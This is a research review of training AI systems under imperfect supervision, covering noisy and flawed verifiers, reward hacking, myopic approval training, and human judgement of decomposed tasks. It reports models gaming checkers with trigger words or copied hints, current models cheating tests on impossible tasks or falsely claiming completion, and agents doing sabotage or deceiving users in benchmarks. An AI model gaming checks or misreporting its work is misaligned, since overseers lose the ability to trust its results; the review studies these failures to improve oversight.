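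The model learned by imitating worked solutions, not from verdicts on them, so this isn't evidence that bad verdicts on hard work are good enough. A solution with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. He and colleagues examined 60 incorrect solutions from each of several language models and found that 11.7 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's steps were wrong, compared with 40 per cent for one version of another model, Command-R. Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions led to an accuracy of 44.8 per cent on the competition problems, and training on Command-R's led to 32.8 per cent, although about 90 per cent of the answers were wrong in both sets. The models that supplied the solutions may have differed in other ways, but the quality of the steps mattered more than the share of right answers. Raising that share made little difference for GPT-4o-mini's solutions.

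Scoring only the final answers would have rejected nearly all of these useful solutions. Supervisors who can't solve a hard problem may therefore still be able to teach by writing out their attempts, provided that most of their steps are sound. Adding subtasks to the whole solutions raised average accuracy over the five tests slightly, from 35.4 to 36.0 per cent, when half of the whole solutions and a tenth of the subtasks had wrong answers.

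## Whether training exploits the substitute signal

Training on a flawed score can make mistakes more common, whereas imitating a flawed solution copies the mistakes already in it. Distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning both carry this risk, because the first trains on a rule or a total in place of careful judgement and the second trains its lower levels on synthetic rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers wanted the reward to measure. How likely this is depends more on which mistakes the signal contains than on how many.

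### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a program checks answers and flips 10 per cent of its verdicts at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. A method that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.58, and one that is right half the time earns 0.50, so training still favours the better method. If the checker passes a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, always at random, the gap between two methods is multiplied by

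1 − a − b.

Now suppose the checker makes no random mistakes but always passes one kind of wrong answer. If honest attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, they earn an average reward of 0.6, while these wrong answers earn 1.0 every time, so training moves the policy towards them. If they make up 1 per cent of attempts at the start, the checker is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and it would score well above the checker with random mistakes in a test before training.

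Labelling rules tend to produce the second kind of error. For example, a rule that marks down invented quotations gives full marks to every land-tax essay that contains no quotations.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the small language model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. They scored each program mainly by the share of three tests it passed. In the main experiment, they picked problems at random and reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at each one. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

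Without noise, the model scored 89.0 per cent late in training. The average drop in score was under 1 percentage point when the researchers reversed up to 20 per cent of the groups, 1.4 points at 25 per cent and 2.0 points at 30 per cent. Measured by each run's best score instead, the drop was about 8 points at 40 per cent and 30 points at 50 per cent.

The training algorithm explains much of this tolerance. It compares attempts at the same problem and gives each one the credit

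A = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Reversing every result in the group turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected credit is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At 30 per cent noise this is 0.4A, so training still moves in the right direction on average. At 50 per cent it is zero, but the model still improved on its untrained score of 48.7 per cent, probably because it lost marks whenever it produced no code.

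The paper's title overstates its results, though the text is more cautious. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Noise applied to each attempt separately did more harm, perhaps because it changed which attempts in a group looked best. At 10 per cent noise, reversing the results of whole attempts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, and reversing individual test results lowered it by 4.6, with two runs of each. Most importantly, Plesner and colleagues drew fresh noise each time the model attempted a problem, so no kind of wrong program passed reliably. They state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

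Two further runs came closer to that case by taking the reward from a language model that predicted the test results. The researchers ran the tests only to measure this judge's accuracy. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 87.1 per cent, against 90.0 when the reward came from real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the judge gave increasingly high scores. This looks like reward hacking, although a single run can't show what the policy had learned to exploit.

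### Wrong answers that always pass

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific flaws into a checker and observed what two small models learned. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors by the checker mostly delayed learning. A flaw that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the model dropped the format and then learned as usual.

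Checkers that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker passed near misses, almost every attempt earned full marks by about the fiftieth training step. The algorithm then had no differences in score to learn from, and progress stopped. When the checker passed anything containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word and kept most of its correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model wrote something resembling a program and gave made-up output as its answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports success rates of 85.6 per cent with a correct checker, 64.3 with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6 with the "python" flaw.

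The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, learning plateaued when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Performance collapsed when the accepted errors were lopsided, even though the checker made fewer mistakes. A likely reason is that a policy scores best with the lopsided checker by aiming away from the right answer.

The extra reward that flawed answers received, multiplied by how often the model produced them at the start, better predicted whether training would exploit the flaw. The policy did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. When a correct checker was used on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

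### Hacks that the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of how hacking grows. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic checks.) They call a wrong answer that passes the check a hack. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of those that are hacks. The reward is p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and q from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward goes up by ten points while correctness falls from 42 to 38.5 per cent. Ye and Benton saw the same divergence when their proxy's scores rose and their expert's fell. In the model, it occurs during training exactly when, at some moment,

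p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p).

Two effects determine whether q grows. The more common hacks are, the more they contribute to the training signal. A change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers, or it may do the opposite. The share of hacks grows if

(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0,

where g, h and n are the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. In the simplest case, the policy has three possible answers, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so hacking grows once hacks make up more than half of the accepted answers. A language model changes all its answers through shared parameters, so its threshold could be higher or lower.

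A developer can't find hacks by studying even a complete record of training, because the same answers would pass and fail whichever of the accepted ones were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that any alarm based on this record alone goes off equally often whether or not there are hacks. They also prove that no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. These are worst-case results. A developer who can see that an accepted answer is absurd has information that the proofs exclude, but that information is unavailable on the hardest tasks.

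#### A checker that sees only the last pair

To test the theory, the researchers gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 122112 becomes 122121121221. The checker looked only at the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error before it, so the model could hack the checker by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject.

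In some runs, the researchers audited accepted answers by looking up whether the whole answer was right. They used the audits to push the policy away from hacks, but first removed the part of the push that would slow the growth of acceptance. If acceptance keeps growing at the same rate, any probability taken from hacks goes to correct answers.

| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
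| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Checker only | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Checker, with audits of all accepted answers | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Checker, with audits of a quarter of them | 99.5 | 95.2 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 when all of them were audited. Training with a simpler correction that left out the adjustment for acceptance improved accuracy more slowly at first but reached about the same level by the end.

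The experiment doesn't show how often hacking occurs in ordinary training, because every prompt offered a hack and the model had practised copying it. It does show that a few reliable verdicts can make training work despite a very poor signal, which supports the 2016 idea of combining an easily obtained proxy with rare careful evaluation. But the audits were always right. An auditor who also looked only at the last pair would have approved every copied hint, so the audits would have provided no correction. Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work.

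### Where the field agrees

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. If the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that reliably pass, training can plateau or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't learn to trigger do limited or gradual damage. In one study, incomplete programming tests raised training scores by 8.4 points and hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

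This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between papers that report imperfect checking is good enough and one that reports noisy data is destructive. The errors in the first group were verdicts flipped at random, while those in the other paper were wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes.

The survey's findings on language models as judges are more worrying for work such as the land-tax essay, which no simple program can check. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. In one experiment, after a policy was trained against a judge with this sort of weakness, 94 per cent of its outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". Dividing a grade into small criteria doesn't remove the problem. When a weak judge graded medical answers this way, the proportion of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 per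 cent during training.

A policy can exploit a flaw in a check only if it can produce the answers that trigger the flaw, so a check that works for one model may fail for a more capable one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the policy's own work at both the start and the end of training. It is uncertain how far their conclusions extend, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies of checkers for agents on long tasks, where people would most want a hierarchy.

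*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find some blind spots without a trusted judge. Testers rewrite a correct answer without changing its meaning, and if the checker rejects the new version, the checker has made an error. They can also change the meaning and see whether the checker still accepts the answer. For the essay, testers could reverse the conclusion drawn from a table of rents, which would catch a judge that ignores the table. This method finds only flaws that somebody thought to test for, and a policy in training may find others.

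### Sub-agents that follow orders and do harm

Amodei and colleagues compare a sub-agent that fails to serve the agent above it with a top-level agent that fails to serve people. They think the comparison might help research on both problems.

Suppose the top-level agent of the office robot orders a sub-agent to clear a desk and rewards it when a camera detects nothing on the desk. The sub-agent could earn the reward without clearing the desk by pulling a plain cloth over everything. It could also throw everything away, including a phone. The desk would then be clear, exactly as ordered. A more accurate camera wouldn't prevent this harm, because the order doesn't cover what happens to the objects.

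The level above provides some protection. If the user later complains about the phone, the top-level agent's reward falls, and it learns to give that order less often. But the sub-agent still earns its synthetic reward each time it throws a phone away, so training still reinforces that behaviour. The system may learn to leave desks alone instead of clearing them properly. To fix the behaviour, someone has to change the synthetic reward. And if the user never connects the missing phone with the robot, the top-level agent learns that the order works well.

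Each kind of subgoal also needs its own check. If each of ten checks has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. Small checks may be easier to get right, but a flawed one does more harm when reaching a subgoal earns a large bonus, as it does in Yan and Lipton's proof.

The experiments with flawed checkers described above had only one level, so they show what a bad synthetic reward could do to a sub-policy but not whether the level above would detect the problem and compensate. A direct test would put a known flaw into the check for one subgoal, then track the sub-policy's reward, how often it really reached the subgoal, and the result of the whole task.

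### Approval in place of later rewards

Hacking can also take several steps. Suppose an agent writes a checklist for an essay on land taxes and then writes the essay. Its reward is the share of the checklist that the essay meets. An easy checklist leads to a reward of 1.0 and a demanding one to 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the checklist step with the reward that follows, so the agent learns to write easy checklists.

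*MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to remove this incentive. Training credits each step only with

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count. The approval plays a similar role to the change in expected result that can serve as a step score, except that the overseer forecasts it and nobody measures it from repeated attempts. If the overseer gives the easy checklist 0.2 and the demanding one 0.8, training favours the demanding one, however well the essay scores afterwards.

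The agent can still plan ahead, because the overseer approves of steps that look likely to be useful later. But *MONA* argues that the agent has no reason to learn strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, since they would earn no extra approval and would probably have some drawback.

Hacking within a single step remains possible. The agent might write an essay that mentions every item on the demanding checklist and explains none of them. *MONA* accepts this risk because single-step hacking is easier to deal with than hacking across several steps. The method's protection must therefore depend on the size of a step. If writing the whole essay counts as one step, the agent has many ways to hack within it.

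An agent trained purely on approval can miss good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Suppose an unusual argument would score 0.9 and a familiar one 0.6, but the overseer expects only 0.4 from the unusual one. Ordinary training could correct this mistake using results, but an agent trained purely on approval would keep choosing the familiar argument. The overseer could revise the forecasts after seeing how each plan turned out, but then results, including those the agent got by fooling a check, would again influence the earlier steps.

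I think the approach suits tasks where people can recognize a sensible next step but can't reliably assess the final product. It doesn't help when they are also systematically wrong about the steps, because the agent learns to do what they mistakenly approve of. Like other feedback on steps, it also needs many judgements.

### Cheating by current models

Two developers' reports from 2026, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 programming tasks that were impossible to complete, it tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed its task in 29 per cent of samples. A model cannot honestly pass an impossible task, so these rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. They also don't show which part of training produced the behaviour.

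Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder, because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's reports contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch nine times in ten, and another 10 per cent contain a subtle one, which they catch one time in ten. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, obvious errors fall to 1 per cent of reports and subtle ones to 9 per cent. Reviewers would then find errors in 1.8 per cent of reports instead of 10 per cent. They might conclude that the system had become more than five times as reliable, although the true error rate had only halved, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

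## Whether hard tasks split into parts that people can judge

Reviewers who overlook a subtle error in finished work might notice it if each checked only a small part. The experiments on iterated amplification could not test this because a program did the splitting. The book summaries covered only one kind of task and one fixed way of dividing it. Other researchers have since asked people to judge single steps of an argument, repair programs in pieces and answer parts of a question. The results vary widely, depending largely on who chose the parts and how much of the whole people could still see.

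### One step of an argument at a time

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organization Ought, starts from a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and may have 100 copies of its own. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for thinking broken up in this way into many small, mostly independent tasks.

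Ought (2020) tested a modest version with real people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with several subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

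Each participant saw one part of the argument, without the rest of it or the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps. People who saw only the main claim could not tell true from false. Using the arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. A simpler version, with quotations attached directly to the main claim, scored 65 per cent, and Ought does not conclude that the extra level helped.

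Even the 69 per cent overstates the accuracy, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. These settings determined how to combine the estimates for a step and how high the result must be for the step to pass. The best settings took nearly the lowest estimate for each step and passed anything above 23 per cent. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent. The same tuning also raised the score for judging claims without any argument, to 55 per cent.

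#### What the judges could not see

Judges disagreed a great deal about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the other settings. In eight, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, a single step was still too complicated.

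One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but such clues were scattered through the text. The second expert had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal, while a whole review might run to 5,000. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

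P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A careful judge who sees only q will therefore get the step wrong, and more judges of the same kind won't help.

Ought's method also rejected 12 true claims in the same setting, partly for a related reason. A critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, so no short quotation can show it. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the rejections, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight.

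Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in words, making each step simpler, and building larger trees. But larger trees make judges more likely to reject true claims, because one failed step is enough to reject a claim. If every claim rests on three others, an argument with two levels has four steps and one with five levels has 121. Judges who pass sound steps 90 per cent of the time, independently, would accept 66 per cent of true claims with four steps and practically none with 121. To accept 89 per cent of true claims with 121 steps, they would have to pass 99.9 per cent of sound steps.

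The experiment covers small inferences about one-page texts, and Ought's staff picked claims that suited a two-level argument. Ought lists no later experiment of this kind with human participants. Its next two publications on factored cognition, both from 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to language models.

### Splits that help programmers

A task can be split into parts without hiding the whole from the people judging it. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people complete programs and split them only to make them easier to read. GPT-4 had written the programs for 30 competition problems, and all of them were wrong. A model reorganized each program into smaller functions and described the purpose of each, without changing what the program did. Thirty programmers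 spent 177 hours on repairs. Eleven of them were experts, including six medallists from national or international competitions.

The researchers scored a split by how well and how quickly people could repair the program:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair and T is the time limit. Suppose a program passes 40 per cent of its tests until someone fixes it completely, and the limit is 60 minutes. A split that leads to the fix after 10 minutes scores 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. One that leads to it after 40 minutes scores 36.

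Wen and colleagues measured this value for different splits of the same programs and asked the programmers what had helped or hindered them. They gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse splits as examples. For each new program, GPT-4 criticized a first split, revised it and chose the most promising revision.

With these splits, the share of programs that the less skilled programmers fully repaired rose from 30 to 63.3 per cent, and the experts' share rose from 56.7 to 90 per cent. The less skilled group got programs to pass 68 per cent of their tests in 12 minutes instead of 40, and did about as well with the splits as experts did without them. The splits helped very little on problems that took less than 25 minutes to repair.

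The quality of the split mattered. Turning every loop and condition into its own function helped less, and so did giving GPT-4 only examples that the researchers had written, with none from actual repairs. When people chose between two splits without trying the repair, they picked the more useful one 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 with examples from actual repairs picked it 78.1 per cent of the time. A developer who asks reviewers which split they prefer may therefore learn nothing about which one helps them.

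Splitting a program into functions was useful in one case because it revealed an error in the program's overall logic. The problem involved a set of doors that affect one another, and the names of the new functions made it obvious that the program treated each door separately. In Ought's set-up, a participant who saw only the function for a single door might reasonably have approved it.

This is the best evidence that splitting can help people supervise difficult work, but the work was unusually easy to check. The programmers had been asked to debug, could see some of the tests, and were skilled enough to solve problems of medium difficulty. Wen and colleagues did not use programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook. They did test whether splits help in judging correctness, but with a model as the judge. With splits, GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs rose from 26.7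 to 62.5 per cent on one set of problems and from 10.2 to 42.9 per cent on another, which is still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Subtasks that leave out the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting on a much wider range of questions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into one. Questions had about nine subtasks on average, and people had to answer one in five of the subtasks.

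The researchers tried this on the questions the model was least confident about. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, based on the majority answer when people worked alone or with subtasks.

| Questions (number) | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search, facts to look up (20) | 45.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| QuALITY, long stories (16) | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
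| Humanity's Last Exam, specialist knowledge (11) | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench, reasoning puzzles (46) | 28.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (12) | 50.0 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Hidden Agenda, tutor with a secret aim (7) | 57.1 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| SHADE-Arena, agent that may commit sabotage (6) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| Web of Lies, assistant that may mislead (4) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| All (122) | 35.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 |

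The groups are tiny, and the gain on FACTS Search amounts to two questions. FACTS Search is still the most convincing success, because splitting questions into subtasks worked better there than either people or the model alone, and people answered nearly half of the subtasks. A question that chains several facts together splits naturally into separate searches. On the long stories, people had to answer only 0.5 per cent of the subtasks, so the improvement over people working alone comes mostly from the model's reading.

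The last three sets in the table, before the total, test whether people can spot deception. Participants read a conversation or a record of an agent's work and had to say whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. The paper's main text reports that subtasks changed accuracy here by zero points, but accuracy itself was zero. Random guessing would get all 17 yes-or-no questions wrong only about once in 131,000 attempts, so something had gone systematically wrong.

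The subtasks did not cover whether the behavior was suspicious. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 with high confidence, so none required a person's input. For these three sets of questions, Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

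Some logic puzzles failed in a similar way. The model translated each character's statement into symbols, but none of the subtasks involved working out which statements could all be true together. Many science questions had a different problem because they required people to satisfy several technical constraints at once. In some cases the model was at least 90 per cent confident in every subtask and still reached a wrong final answer. The drop from 50 to 8.3 per cent may be slightly exaggerated because the right answer was always the first option, and people working alone chose that option more often than chance.

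#### A second attempt

In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues) reported results from a revised method on eight sets of safety-related questions. Google's Gemini now had to state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask served it. People could edit the suggested answers and review the final answer.

People's accuracy over all 3,957 questions was 64.5 per cent with subtasks and 62.5 per cent without. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy was 21.8 per cent with subtasks and 36.2 per cent without. In 1,000 questions, people would correctly answer about 80 that Gemini got wrong if they had subtasks, and about 132 if they did not. On one set of detailed plans for a robot, people correctly judged 84.9 per cent of the unsafe plans with subtasks and 89.7 per cent without.

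A likely reason is that people mostly checked answers the model had already filled in. On the largest set of questions, every subtask had a suggested answer in 86.5 per cent of sessions. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't confirm participants were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from who was in each condition.

### Poor splits and tasks that resist splitting

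The failures on deception are only weak evidence against splitting as such. The splits left out the question that mattered, and people working alone got all four Web of Lies questions right. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask, for each passage, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They would also require every split to include the step that decides the answer, which should help with the logic puzzles. In the second study, the parts may have been reasonable, but the suggested answers made people's judgements less independent.

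The graduate science questions are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues mainly blame gaps in knowledge, and their participants were not specialists. Complementary labels are another option when a question can't be divided, since a specialist may be able to rule out one answer without understanding the rest.

Ought's results come closest to showing that splitting itself fails. Better instructions might reduce the disagreement between judges, but when the evidence against a claim is spread over a whole review, any short extract will leave most of it out. The success with programs suggests a compromise in which people work on one part but can consult everything else. Judges would then need to understand more than a small piece, and the compromise won't work if the whole is too long for anyone to consult usefully. An essay on land taxes is short enough to consult in full, but the research behind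 it may not be.

Yan and Lipton's proof assumed that people can supply a function that specifies where each part of a task should end. These experiments suggest that this assumption is hard to meet. Programmers could not recognize a helpful split by looking at it, and a capable model divided a conversation about a malicious link into questions about gardening.

### When the parts still need judgement

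All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong. Their main example is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a new AI agent is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can settle this by deploying the agent and waiting to see whether it does serious harm.

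Dividing the assessment produces some easy parts, such as checking that the code for an experiment runs correctly. It also produces harder questions, such as how much people can learn about the new agent from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Experts may disagree about the answer however narrowly the question is phrased, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, all assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly.

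Experts can also share a mistake for decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. If they had divided a question about light into ten smaller ones, many of their answers would have depended on the aether. Experiments eventually exposed the error, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on such corrections, since the first clear sign of a wrong assessment might be a catastrophe.

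Training on human approval leaves in the errors that reviewers miss, so splitting a task would help if it let reviewers catch more of them. Suppose 10 per cent of reports contain subtle errors, and training removes these errors in the same proportion as reviewers catch them. If splitting raised the share caught from one in ten to one in two, 5 per cent of reports would still contain such errors, instead of 9 per cent. But errors that no single part contains would survive, as would errors that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A reviewer who checks the code function by function might miss this. AI agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

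### Correct parts and a wrong total

Suppose that people judge every part well. Someone still has to combine the verdicts, and the right way to do this depends on whether the errors are related. Take five judges who each answer the same question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

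10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If five judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and always err together, the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, so five judges are no more accurate than one. Partial dependence also reduces the benefit of using several judges. If the judges rely on the same source for a fifth of questions and answer the others independently, the majority is wrong about 2.7 per cent of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 2 per cent.

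Shi and colleagues found that Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were both wrong on about 25 per cent of held-out questions, roughly twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Errors by people and models overlapped less, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.60 between the two models. A human judge therefore adds more new information than a second model does, at least until the human starts to follow the first model's suggestions.

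Pieces of evidence, like judges, can depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a new agent is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose the papers report their results accurately, the chance of scheming is initially 50 per cent, and each result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If we treat the results as independent, they multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is false, in which case the papers would have had the same results even if the agent were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent.

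The dependence can come from AI agents that share weights and training data, from reviewers who share biases, or from research that shares methods. Some of it is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. Asking an AI agent to pick the few papers that matter most would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues would rather have agents design a few new experiments that capture what the larger body of research found.

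Related errors can do less harm than independent ones. Suppose an essay is sound only if all five of its sections are, and judges wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound sections. They would reject 41 per cent of sound essays if their errors were independent, but only 10 per cent if the errors always occurred together. Related errors are most dangerous when several findings are supposed to confirm the same conclusion, as they usually are in safety assessments.

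### When splitting is still worth it

Bowkis and colleagues concede that dividing a task is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They regard it as an open question how often this is true of safety research. The number of parts matters too. Suppose an essay is rejected if any of its five sections is rejected. Five independent judges who each wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound sections will then reject more sound essays than a single judge who wrongly rejects 30 per cent of them. To match the single judge, each of the five would have to wrongly reject fewer than 7 per cent of sound sections.

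The main alternative is to train on easier tasks, but developers then have no direct way to check whether the ability carries over to the hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that adding more tasks with checkable answers will be enough. They are less worried that a system will behave differently once people use it, because developers can keep training it on new data.

Splitting could help developers find out whether an ability that a system learned from easier tasks carries over to hard ones. They might split a sample of hard tasks, have people judge the parts carefully, and use the results to check the system. This would take far fewer human judgements than splitting every training task, but the check would only be as good as the splits and the way developers combined the judgements.
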